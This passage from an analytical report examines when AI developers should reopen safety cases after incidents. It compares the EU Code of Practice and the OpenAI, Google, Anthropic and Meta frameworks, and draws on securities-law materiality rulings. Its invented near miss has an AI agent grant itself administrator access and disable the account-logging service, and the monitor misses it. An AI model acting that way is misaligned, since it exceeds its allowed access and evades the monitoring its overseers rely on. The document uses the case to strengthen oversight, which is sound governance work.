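Their example also includes evidence that managers under pressure to keep a system online don't follow the shutdown plan. They suggest having an independent authority oversee shutdown decisions. For the same reason, our trigger treats an unfinished review as a failed one, since otherwise the easiest way to keep the model online would be to review slowly.

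### What others have built

Engineers have built parts of such a system for vehicles and other machines. *ACCESS* (2024), which predates Carlan and colleagues' proposal, includes a prototype that re-evaluates a safety case using live data, with an autonomous underwater vehicle as the case study. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), designers tag certain claims in advance. If the running system keeps raising alerts, engineers reopen the tagged claims and rank them by their importance to safety and the cost of new evidence. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on military software, describes a tool that produces a time-stamped safety record whenever someone patches the software. The paper rates the tool at level 5 to 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, roughly a prototype that works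 in realistic conditions.

For AI, Lee and colleagues offer a written pattern for the claim that a system remains acceptably safe after an update. The developer must show that it followed its procedure for changes, that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one on safety tests, and that the indicators are within limits it declared beforehand. The comparison of versions is the weak point, because a small test can easily miss a real decline, and many small declines can add up if the developer compares each version only with the previous one. Comparing each version with the one the safety case originally covered would be safer. Lee and colleagues' case study, an AI system that scores bids for government contracts, uses a different pattern, so it does not test this one.

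There are still no settled rules for how evidence from deployment should strengthen or invalidate a claim. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026) lists this as an open problem. *Accountable partial understanding* (October 2026) adds that AI agents' prompts, tools and code may change faster than people can update the argument, and that an AI tool may have selected or summarised the evidence those people are reading.

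### Defeater Cards

A reviewer who joined the company last month needs to know why anyone doubted a claim in the first place. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a short standard record for each defeater, based on a review of 46 papers. A card starts with an identifier, a tag, the type of defeater, a version number, a date and a status, such as open or mitigated. The other fields answer six questions:

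| Question | Fields |
|---|---|
| What? | The claim or evidence affected, the defeater itself, and how it came to light |
| Why? | The reasoning, the assumptions behind it, and its severity |
| Who? | The expertise of the people who examined it, and any automated tools they used |
| When? | The triggering event, how often it occurs, and the stage of the system's life |
| Where? | The component and the operating conditions |
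| How? | Monitoring and mitigation, how reliable they are, their limits, and the remaining risk |

The first case study is a drone that flies beyond its operator's sight. Its safety case claimed that the drone reliably detects nearby hazards, partly because it combines radar, a camera and radio signals from other aircraft. In glare or partial cloud the sensors sometimes disagreed, and in 15 of 100 test missions the drone switched back and forth between avoiding an object and ignoring it. Writing the card exposed an unexamined assumption in the argument, that more sensors mean more reliability. When the sensors are badly calibrated, combining them can amplify their errors. The card also shows that the fix is only partial. Engineers can stop the camera from pointing too near the sun, but not on every type of drone, and several sensors could still degrade together.

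The second is a circuit made of DNA, a technology that could one day deliver drugs to a target in the body. The claim was that the circuit reliably registers the order in which chemical signals arrive. In the laboratory its timing drifted because the designers had derived its tolerances from idealised conditions. After the researchers adjusted the length of the DNA strands and the concentrations, the timing came within 5% of predictions, although the circuit is still sensitive to temperature and to the ageing of its ingredients.

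The case studies show that people who know a system well can fill in the cards, and that this can expose hidden assumptions. Gohar and colleagues leave user studies to future work, so it is not known whether the cards help reviewers make better decisions. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer fills its files with minor defeaters to look thorough.

A card is incomplete as a trigger because it has a field for the triggering event but none for a threshold, a deadline, or whoever must act when the event occurs. "Who?" refers to the people who examined the defeater. A company could add the three missing fields with little effort.

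### Which defeater to examine first

One surprise can raise many doubts at once, and small doubts add up quickly. Barrett, Fox and colleagues calculate that for 95% confidence in a fragment of a safety case with seven elements, a developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each element. Under Assurance 2.0, the method they use, a claim has no support until the team has dealt with every defeater beneath it. The team still has to choose which defeater to examine first, and the sooner it finds a fatal one, the less time people spend relying on a false claim.

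They recommend starting with defeaters that attack a step in the reasoning. Next come those that would force the biggest changes to the system or the argument, because such changes can make work on smaller defeaters pointless. The team then scores the rest:

score = (*w*₁ × probability + *w*₂ × impact) / (*w*₃ × effort)

Probability is the chance that the defeater turns out to be right. Impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the team refuted it. Effort is the team's estimate of the work involved. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the team chooses the weights. With all the weights set to 1, their example gives:

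| Defeater | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of attack can go undetected for weeks | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Managers under pressure may not follow the shutdown plan | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The team would therefore look at undetected attacks first. But impact barely affects the result, since the scores without it would be 1.25 and 0.81, in the same order. Probability may not separate defeaters well either. When Barrett, Fox and colleagues had 50 copies of a small OpenAI model estimate the probabilities of eight defeaters to the cyber template, seven came out between 62% and 73%. When probabilities are this close, the ranking mostly reflects effort, so the team does the easy checks first whether or not they matter.

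The score also leaves out the harm of ignoring a defeater that is right. A company could include it by ranking defeaters by *p* × *M* / *R*, using the same probability (*p*), harm from a miss (*M*) and effort of a review (*R*) that determine whether a review is worth doing. If a failed shutdown would do ten times as much harm as an attack that goes undetected for weeks, the shutdown plan moves to the top of the list. These estimates would be rough too, but to make them the team would at least have to discuss what it could lose.

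### Searching for defeaters with language models

Thinking of defeaters takes experience and imagination, and people who built a system tend to be bad at imagining how it fails. *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on two safety cases, one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams and one for a drone's battery. Human analysts had already listed defeaters for both. Given one claim at a time and no background information, the model fully identified more than half of the known defeaters and partly identified more than a third. For the battery, it also suggested five plausible defeaters that the analysts had missed, including that the drone might use extra power dodging birds that attack it.

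The model was poor at identifying defeaters that involve an unstated assumption. One claim about the collider relied on monitoring a 10 MHz signal, and the model missed the possibility that a similar signal could be mistaken for it. A company needs the most help with this kind of defeater, because it can read its stated assumptions itself.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and current models would very likely find more. Telling which of their suggestions are good is harder. In a later experiment, reported in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026), two experts rated 171 AI-written defeaters for the collider and for a car's cruise control. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When rating the reasons given for the cruise-control defeaters,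 the experts agreed in 42 of 75 cases, about what chance would produce. This is partly because both gave most of the reasons top marks, which raises the agreement expected by chance and so lowers kappa.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to grade defeaters as the experts had. Its average F1 score was 0.84, where 1 means no missed or wrong labels. The program is faster and more consistent than two people, but because it learned from their ratings, it is unlikely to be better than they were at judging which defeaters matter. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) extends the approach by having language models review whole safety cases.

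Rohlinger and colleagues also cite an objection from NASA's Graydon that some of these searches treat any hazard or failure condition as a defeater, when a defeater should be a flaw in the argument. He adds that a generic search may not replace a proper safety analysis. For example, "the battery might fail" is a hazard that a competent analysis would already list, while "we tested the battery only in warm weather" is a defeater that someone has to read the evidence to find.

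### Events that no indicator covers

The main objection to this approach is that every indicator starts with someone's idea of what could go wrong. Suppose a criminal uses our company's model to impersonate an employee on the phone and talks a help desk into resetting an administrator's password. The attack needs no software flaw, so the exercise score hasn't moved. Every indicator is within its limits, yet the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk may well be false. Ratiu and colleagues raise this objection to their own method. They say that perhaps no set of indicators is enough in a complex and changing world, and that a large safety case has too many claims to give each one an indicator.

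They respond by adding indicators about the indicators, which they call meta-SPIs. The most important one fires when the system causes a loss and no indicator lower in the argument gave warning. Others fire when staff can't find the cause of a breach, when a breach recurs after a fix, or when new breaches arrive before staff have finished analysing the old ones. All of them can fire even if nobody foresaw the particular failure.

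This works best for a fleet of cars, which has plenty of minor accidents to learn from. With a powerful AI model, the first loss could be very large, so a general trigger should cover near misses too. For the cyber case, it could read: "If someone uses the model in an attack that succeeds or nearly succeeds, and no indicator crossed its threshold beforehand, the owner reopens both the claim the attack contradicts and the claim that our indicators are sufficient." After the help-desk attack, reopening the second claim would make reviewers ask what other attacks need no software flaw.

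A general trigger is slower than a specific one, because someone has to work out which claim the event contradicts. It also depends on the developer hearing about the attack. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with governments and specialist firms and join groups that share threat information. They concede that harm could still spread faster than anyone notices it, especially if the developer has published the model for download. The developer can reopen its safety case for such a model, but it can't recall the copies, so the review will mostly affect what it releases next.

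## What AI developers' frameworks say about reassessment

The trigger for the hacking claim specified an event, a threshold, an owner and a deadline. The rules in AI developers' published safety frameworks usually specify some events and leave most of the rest open. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with frameworks. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all published new texts in 2026, and three of the four share wording with a European code of practice.

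A framework covers all of a company's models, and the safety argument for each model usually goes in a separate document, which may be called a model report, a risk report or a preparedness report. An incident can show that the argument for a model is wrong while the framework is fine, or that the framework itself is missing something. Different rules apply in the two cases.

None of the reassessment clauses uses the phrase "material new information", which readers who know securities law might expect. The closest wordings are "materially undermined" in the European code and "noteworthy new information", which Anthropic uses for a narrow purpose.

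### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A company can sign and follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to help show that it meets those duties. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter.

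Before releasing a model, a signatory gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report. Under Measure 7.2, the report must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable. It must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, so the developer has to write down some defeaters in advance.

Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

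- One of the conditions listed in the report has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) or affordances (what it has access to, such as tools) have changed materially or will do so.
- The way people use the model, or build it into other systems, has changed materially or will do so.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- Something has materially weakened the link between test results and real use, testing methods have materially improved, or the risk assessment looks materially inaccurate for another reason.

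The last example covers undercutting defeaters. Discovering that models recognise a particular test would qualify, even though nobody has been hurt and the model has not changed.

The example about incidents is the only one of the middle three without the word "materially". Read literally, it makes any near miss grounds for an update, even one with little bearing on the justification. Measure 1.3, which sets out when a company must reassess its whole framework, covers only incidents and near misses that are "likely to indicate" that a model's risks are not acceptable. Measure 7.6 probably means something similar, since its examples illustrate a general test, but a cautious developer would at least look at every near miss.

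Under Measure 1.2, updating the report requires a full risk assessment, in which the developer must identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, add safeguards and start again. The developer can keep any parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate. This comes close to reopening only the affected claims, if the developer knows which claims depend on which.

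The Code's deadline for reassessment is vague. The developer should finish "within a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for it, or before release if it is changing the model itself. It then has five business days to give the AI Office the confirmed update. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are much stricter, with the first report due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. A developer could therefore have to report an incident within a week but have no fixed date for saying whether its safety argument still holds.

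Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, even if nothing has happened. They are exempt if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model.

### OpenAI's version of the same test

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, serves as the company's public summary under the Code and as its framework under a Californian law on frontier AI. OpenAI says that it documents why a model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may fail. It uses the Code's test for updating a Model Report too, but several details differ:

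| | The Code | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents given as examples | Serious incidents and near misses, involving the model or a similar one | A serious incident |
| Changes in use | Any material change in how people use the model or build it into AI systems | Use, or integration into OpenAI's systems, that materially increases risk |
| Doubts about the tests | Given as an example | Not mentioned |
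| Every six months | Provide an updated report | Determine whether to update the report |
| First exemption from the six-month rule | Capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed | Capabilities have not materially changed |

These differences have less legal effect than the table might suggest, because the examples only illustrate the general test and a public summary can't reduce a company's obligations under the Code. But employees dealing with an incident will probably look for it among the examples, which don't include near misses.

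The change to the exemption could matter more. A model can become more inclined to deceive its users without becoming more capable. If that happened, the developer couldn't claim under the Code's wording that nothing had changed, but under OpenAI's wording it could skip the six-month update unless it recognised the new behaviour as grounds for one under the general test.

As a first step, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations at "trigger points" to find out whether a model needs more safeguards or an updated report. The two possible trigger points are the release of an updated model and having reason to believe that a model's risk profile may have materially changed. The second is hard to use as a trigger because someone has to reach that belief first. The Code makes lighter evaluations compulsory and suggests trigger points that are easier to observe, such as a date or an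 amount of training compute.

OpenAI handles incidents under a separate response plan, which covers detection, severity, root causes and reports to the authorities. It says its risk assessments may draw on incident investigations. But its description of the response plan includes no step where investigators check whether the model's justification still holds.

OpenAI may soon change these rules. When it published the framework, OpenAI called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it said it was rewriting that older document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases for training include a section on investigating misalignment incidents, and the company is working on a framework to codify the guidelines. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from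 November, also covers incident response and disclosure.

### Google: safety cases that "may be updated"

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out on 17 April and was still the newest version on Google DeepMind's list in July. It requires a safety case once a model reaches a "critical capability level", at which the model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards.

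After release, Google's safety cases "may be updated as a result of post-market monitoring", which includes information about incidents. Staff send any material update to "the appropriate governance function" for review, but the clause does not require them to send a decision to leave the safety case unchanged. The governance body therefore reviews safety cases in which staff have already accepted that something was wrong, but may never learn about incidents that staff decided did not warrant a change.

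The optional wording is odd because incidents can be part of the evidence. According to Google, a safety case about misuse may draw on how often related events have happened and how severe they were, which supports a claim about rates. It may also compare the model with other public models, based on what they can do and how well protected they are. If a safety case rests on a low number of past incidents, a new incident changes the evidence even if nobody updates the document.

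Google does use the European test elsewhere, in wording that would also have worked for a safety case after an incident. A new version of a model needs another capability assessment if it has gained capabilities that could "materially undermine" the justification for accepting its risks. Google also reviews the framework every year, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or the company's adherence to it, has been materially undermined.

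A model below the critical level has no safety case to reopen, but an incident might show that the model had reached that level after all. Google says it tries to learn from incidents, but doesn't say that one would trigger a new capability assessment.

### Anthropic: a calendar instead of an incident trigger

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, relies mainly on scheduled reassessment. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and the riskier internal ones.

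Between reports, Anthropic must do an extra analysis of a single model in two situations. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. In that case, it must publish the analysis within 30 days. Both rules depend on a model's capability or risk, so an incident could trigger the second only by leading Anthropic to make that determination.

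Each Risk Report must look back at certain decisions to start using models internally between reports and say whether they still appear reasonable in light of "noteworthy new information". This review is useful, but it covers only those decisions and happens only when the next report is due.

Another clause is more likely to bring an incident into a report. It requires Anthropic to track noteworthy departures, even temporary ones, from the safeguards described in a Risk Report, and to report them, generally in a later report. Switching off a monitor for a week would probably qualify, but a miss by a monitor that ran as described might not, because the company's practice hadn't changed.

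The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body that can ask for an external review.

### Meta: a named official and a few numbers

Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, has the firmest wording about incidents. Meta "will" promptly update a model's preparedness report after "a change in circumstances that materially alters our previous risk assessment". The framework's examples are a major incident and widening access to a model, such as by releasing it for download. The Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for these reports.

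Meta's trigger for reassessment has two gaps. It may not cover the discovery that an old safety test never worked, because new knowledge may not count as a change in circumstances. It also omits the Code's phrase "reasonable grounds to believe". Read literally, Meta's duty begins only when a change actually alters the assessment, and the company can't be sure of that until it has redone part of the assessment.

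Meta does give some numbers. For example, on one set of questions about biological weapons, it will release a model only if at least 80% of the answers are refusals or otherwise safe. Under a typical range of attacks, the minimum is 40%. These minimums could easily become safety performance indicators. If a new jailbreak reduced the share of safe answers under attack to 30%, the model would no longer meet Meta's standard for release. Meta promises to keep monitoring its safeguards after release, but doesn't say that falling below a minimum reopens the report.

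### The clauses side by side

| Text | Event named | Standard | Who decides | Deadline | Required or optional | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | Serious incident or near miss, involving the model or a similar one, and four other kinds of grounds | Reasonable grounds to believe that the justification is materially undermined | The developer | A "reasonable" time, then 5 business days to reach the AI Office | Required | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce the risk |
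| OpenAI | Serious incident, material change in capability, riskier use | The same as the Code | OpenAI, with no official named for this decision | None after an incident, but a check every six months | Required, "as appropriate" | Details of assessments when a model launches |
| Google | Incidents in the areas of risk it tracks | None stated for incidents | Staff, with a governance body reviewing material updates | None | Optional | No regular publication, but it aims to tell governments about some serious risks |
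| Anthropic | No incident, only a more capable or riskier model | "Significantly" more capable or risky than models already analysed | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Risk Reports | 30 days for a riskier internal model, otherwise the next report | Required for those models | Risk Reports and single-model analyses, with some redactions |
| Meta | Major incident, wider access | A change in circumstances that materially alters the risk assessment | Director of Alignment and Risk, under the Chief AI Officer | "Promptly" | Required | Preparedness reports, with some redactions |

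None of the five texts gives a number of days for deciding whether an incident has damaged the argument.

### One near miss under all five

In an invented example, a developer sells an AI agent that maintains computer networks. The developer's safety argument includes the claim that a monitor will raise an alert if the agent tries to give itself more access. On 20 April, while dealing with a failed backup at a freight company, the agent creates an administrator account for itself and turns off the service that logs new accounts. The monitor raises no alert. A technician notices the account the next morning and deletes it, and the freight company loses nothing.

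This near miss shows that the monitoring claim is false. What the developer then has to do depends on which text it follows.

Under the Code, the developer has to update its Model Report and reassess the affected risks, because near misses are among the named examples and this one contradicts part of the justification. The developer could take one month or three months to do this and call either reasonable.

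Under Meta's framework, the event is probably too small to be a major incident. But one of the threats Meta tracks is an AI system that disables or evades its monitors. The director would find it hard to argue that the event leaves the risk assessment unchanged, and so would have to update the report promptly.

Under OpenAI's framework, the event probably isn't a serious incident, so reassessment depends on the general test. Someone has to know that the argument relied on the monitor and decide that its failure is material. If nobody does, the six-month check may not help, because the agent's capabilities haven't materially changed. The Code's version of the exemption has a similar weakness, because the agent may have had this tendency since its release, in which case its propensities haven't changed either. Both exemptions depend on whether the model has changed, so they can apply even when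 an unchanged model turns out to be riskier than anyone thought.

Under Google's framework, staff may update the safety case if the model has reached a critical capability level. If it has reached only a lower level that Google tracks for stealth, the company periodically assesses misalignment risk, and the event would presumably come up at the next assessment.

Under Anthropic's policy, the developer can wait for its next Risk Report, which need not cover events from the 30 days before publication. A report published on 19 May with a cutoff of 19 April could therefore leave out the near miss. The next report might not appear until 19 November, seven months after the near miss, but it would contain a fresh assessment of the risk even if nobody had recognised the near miss as important.

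Now suppose the technician doesn't notice the account, criminals find it, and the freight company's network is down for two weeks. An update would then clearly be warranted under the Code and the OpenAI and Meta frameworks, even though the claim about the monitor is no more false than before. The general tests concern the argument, but most of OpenAI's and Meta's examples concern harm or greater capability. Employees who follow the examples will in effect be using a severity threshold.

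If the near miss had instead involved a rival's agent with a similar monitor, it would clearly be grounds for updating the report only under the Code. OpenAI reassesses its framework at least once a year and lists incidents elsewhere in the industry among the factors for doing so. Google's clause is broad enough to cover a rival's incident, but it is optional.

### The dispute over flexible wording

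Developers have good reasons to avoid rigid rules, and Anthropic's experience is the best documented. Its first policy, from 2023, required evaluations every three months. A year later, Anthropic (2026) admitted completing one round three days late and said the delay had improved the results. It moved to a six-month interval because the shorter one had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It also stopped naming tests in advance, arguing that they could miss new risks or be too cautious.

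Precise thresholds have gone out of date too. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A fixed list of incidents would probably age similarly, and it would let a company ignore a new kind of event because the list didn't mention it. The Code deals with this by presenting its lists as examples, and companies are asked to interpret its rules according to their purpose.

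In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI makes a different argument for flexibility. It concludes that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow in practice. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Critics object that the developer itself decides whether a trigger for reassessment has been met. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle and complains that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI notes that Anthropic's Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the update overall but finds that Google still depends on internal judgement with limited external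 accountability.

An honest company could still set the threshold for review too high, because it pays for the review while other people bear much of the harm from a missed defeater. Suppose that, counting everyone's losses, a review is worth doing whenever the chance that a claim has been defeated exceeds 1%. If the company expects to bear only a fifth of the loss, the review is worth the cost to the company only above 5%. The word "materially" is vague enough to allow either threshold, and the company doesn't have to record which one it used.

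Outsiders have little chance of noticing when a developer decides not to reopen its safety argument after an incident. To check that decision, they would need to know that the incident happened, what the argument said, and why the developer left it unchanged. The Code requires a changelog when a developer updates its report, but has no equivalent for a decision not to update. Developers must keep track of key decisions about risk and show them to the AI Office on request. These arguably include decisions not to reopen the argument, but the Office would have to know to ask, and the public has no right to request them.

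The case for flexibility is convincing about which events should trigger reassessment, but much weaker about deadlines, owners and records. A developer can promise, without predicting next year's incidents, that a named person will decide within ten working days whether each one affects the safety argument and write a paragraph explaining why. The work of writing full reports isn't a good objection, since the first step can be a light check of the kind OpenAI describes.

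The Code's list of foreseeable conditions could also settle part of the dispute. The developer writes it for one model and can revise it with each report, so it should go out of date more slowly than a list meant for the whole industry. However, the developer can make the conditions vague, and the Code doesn't require them to be made public, nor has OpenAI promised to do so. Publishing some conditions would help attackers, but the Code already allows companies to remove such details from what they publish, and many other conditions would be harmless to publish. If the network company had published the condition "the monitor misses a real attempt by the agent to give itself more access", the freight company's technician could have pointed to it on 21 April.

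## Securities law: what counts as material

The European Code and OpenAI's framework call for an update when something has "materially undermined" the justification for a model's risks, and a company can read "materially" strictly or loosely. US judges have spent decades interpreting the same term in securities law, which bars a company that sells shares from misleading investors about a material fact. Materiality is how important information must be before a duty to act or disclose applies.

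### The total mix

In 1969 National Industries bought 34% of TSC's voting shares from TSC's founder and then placed five nominees on its ten-member board, as LexPlug's *TSC Indus., Inc. v. Northway, Inc* recounts. When the board proposed selling TSC's assets to National, Northway, a shareholder, sued. The document used to solicit shareholders' votes for the sale had left out that National's president was also the chairman of TSC's board.

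In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider it important. To meet that standard, the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. The appeal court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court rejected that standard as too low because it would lead companies afraid of lawsuits to bury shareholders in trivial information.

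How much a fact matters depends on what people already know. TSC had told its shareholders about the 34% stake and the five nominees, so they could see that National had influence over the board. Learning who chaired the board might have added little, and the Court refused to rule the omission material without a trial. Similarly, the first report of a new kind of jailbreak may matter much more to a safety case than the tenth report of a kind it already allows for.

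### Probability and magnitude

The total mix is harder to judge when the fact concerns something that may never happen. In 1977 and 1978 a manufacturer called Basic publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, though it was talking to a buyer. It announced the merger in December 1978, and people who had sold their shares between the first denial and the announcement sued.

Some courts had followed a simple rule that merger talks were immaterial until the two sides had agreed on the deal's price and structure. The Supreme Court rejected that rule in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), holding that materiality depends on how likely the deal is to go through and how much it would matter to the company. Judges can estimate the likelihood from evidence such as board resolutions and instructions to bankers.

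Suppose a company is worth $1 billion and faces these uncertain events:

| Event | Probability | Effect on the company's value | Probability × effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| It loses a small lawsuit | 90% | $2 million | $1.8 million |
| It merges, judged after one exploratory phone call | 0.5% | $400 million | $2 million |
| It merges, judged after the board has hired bankers | 25% | $400 million | $100 million |

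The lawsuit and the phone call each change the expected value of the company by about 0.2%, so a reasonable investor would probably ignore both. Once the board has hired bankers, the merger's expected value is 10% of the company's value, even though the deal will probably fall through. A rule that treated a merger as material only after the parties agreed on a price would leave investors uninformed at that point. However, the Court didn't tell judges to multiply probability by magnitude, and it named no percentage at which an event becomes material.

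### Matrixx: how few reports are too few?

Matrixx Initiatives sold Zicam, a nasal spray and gel for colds that made up about 70% of its sales. Investors who later sued the company said that from 1999 to 2004 it received reports that some users had lost their sense of smell (anosmia). Liptak (2011), in *Supreme Court Rules Against Zicam Maker*, notes that Matrixx did not disclose these reports and told investors in 2003 that it was "poised for growth".

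According to the investors' complaint, three medical professionals had told Matrixx about a total of more than ten patients. One had also sent the company summaries of older studies linking zinc, an ingredient of Zicam, to loss of smell. Nine users had sued by early 2004. That February, Matrixx issued a press release calling the allegations "completely unfounded and misleading". Four days later, a television programme reported on the patients, and the shares fell by almost 24%.

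Matrixx asked the courts to dismiss the investors' lawsuit. Pillsbury's *High Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Materiality Test* explains that the company argued the reports could not be material because the investors had not alleged a statistically significant number of them. A result is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce it. The argument had some merit, because colds can themselves take away a person's sense of smell, so some Zicam users would have lost theirs anyway. A drug company that had to announce every complaint would also be making announcements constantly.

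The trial court agreed with Matrixx, but the appeals court reversed. In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the investors. It reasoned that doctors and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance, so a reasonable investor may do so too. The data for a significance test may not exist, because a side effect can be too rare to show up in a study, and deliberately exposing people to a suspected harm may be unethical.

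The Court rejected a bright-line rule and told judges to consider the "source, content, and context" of the reports, as vLex's *High Court Again Rejects Bright Line Rule For Pleading Materiality* describes. The sources were medical researchers. The content was a serious injury with a plausible cause, from a remedy for a minor illness that many other products also treat. The context was that Matrixx depended on Zicam for most of its income, and that the press release suggested studies had cleared Zicam of causing anosmia when Matrixx had done no such studies.

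Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality* stresses that the ruling does not require companies to disclose every adverse report, and that statistical significance is still relevant. The Court decided only that the lawsuit could go ahead, without finding that Zicam had caused anosmia or that Matrixx had committed fraud. In 2009, five years after the television report, the FDA warned consumers to stop using the product, according to OINDP News' *US Supreme Court rules against Matrixx in Zicam case* (2011).

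An AI developer that waits for statistical significance before reopening a claim makes the same mistake as Matrixx. In the invented example of the ransomware chatbot, it took seven events to contradict the claim about the chatbot's rate, but only one to remove the claim's support.

### The 5% rule of thumb

Many accountants treat an error in a company's accounts as immaterial if it changes a figure such as earnings by less than 5%. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, accepted this test as a first step in Staff Accounting Bulletin 99, printed in the Federal Register (1999). But they wrote that it is "only the beginning of an analysis of materiality".

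Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $100 million and it reports $101 million, of which $2 million is a mistake. The error is only 2% of earnings, but without it the company would have missed the forecast. Under the bulletin, a small error can be material if, for example, it hides a missed forecast or an illegal transaction, turns a loss into a profit, or increases managers' pay.

The SEC staff were worried about small errors that matter, but companies have also used the freedom to exercise judgment to dismiss large ones. In *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, Acito, Burks and Johnson read letters between companies and the SEC about accounting errors. In most of the cases they reviewed, managers judged the error immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a lot and in several periods. Managers usually admitted this and argued that the error was unimportant anyway.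 Some may have been right, but a company that is allowed to look beyond the number will often find a reason not to act. A numerical threshold therefore works better as a trigger for automatic review than as a safe harbour that exempts smaller errors.

### A clock that starts with a decision

Deciding whether an incident is material takes time, and a company can drag out the decision to delay disclosure. For cyberattacks, a rule the SEC adopted in 2023 requires a listed company that discovers an attack to decide "without unreasonable delay" whether it is material. If it is, the company must describe the attack in a public filing, under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, within four business days of that decision.

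A company that discovers a break-in on Monday 2 March 2026 and decides on Tuesday 10 March that it is material must file by Monday 16 March. If it puts off the decision until 24 March, it has until 30 March to file. The limit of four business days runs from the decision, so prompt disclosure also depends on the duty to decide promptly. When the SEC adopted the rule, its examples of unreasonable delay included postponing a committee meeting beyond the time it normally takes to gather the members, and extending the company's own deadlines during an incident.

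The Code of Practice for AI models also sets a vague deadline followed by a fixed one. The EU's AI Office could clarify the vague one by publishing its own examples.

At first, some companies filed under Item 1.05 without having judged an attack material. In January 2024, Microsoft used it to report that Russian state hackers had read some of its staff's emails, but said the attack had not materially affected its operations. That May, the SEC official in charge of company filings asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for attacks they had judged material and to report others under a general heading, so that investors could tell which attacks mattered.

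In May 2025, five banking and securities associations petitioned the SEC to rescind the rule, according to DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025). They argued that public filings conflict with confidential reporting to the authorities and that ransomware gangs use the rule to pressure victims. Before the rule took effect, one gang had already reported a victim to the SEC for failing to file. In April 2026, with the rule still in force, the associations asked the SEC to rescind or considerably narrow both it and a related rule on annual reports (Gharia, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*, 2026).

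Their best objections are about disclosing an attack to the public while it may still be under way. A duty to re-examine a safety argument needn't involve public disclosure, so an AI policy could use the same deadline without this problem.

### The reasonable safety reviewer

The investors' test is easy to adapt to safety cases. An event would be material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable safety reviewer would see it as significantly altering the total mix of evidence for a claim. The reviewer knows the safety case, including its assumptions, and has no stake in the product.

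"Substantial likelihood" refers to how likely a reasonable reviewer is to consider the incident important, so an incident can be material even if the claim is unlikely to be false. A reasonable reviewer would take even a 2% chance that the claim is false seriously if missing a defeated claim would be a hundred times as bad as doing a review.

A recent decision by Anthropic fits this test. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models because of "recent incident disclosures", although it thought its arguments probably still supported the old rating of "very low". A handful of incidents among a vast number of model runs would probably not be statistically significant, but Anthropic's reviewers changed their rating anyway, much as a doctor might have stopped recommending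 Zicam.

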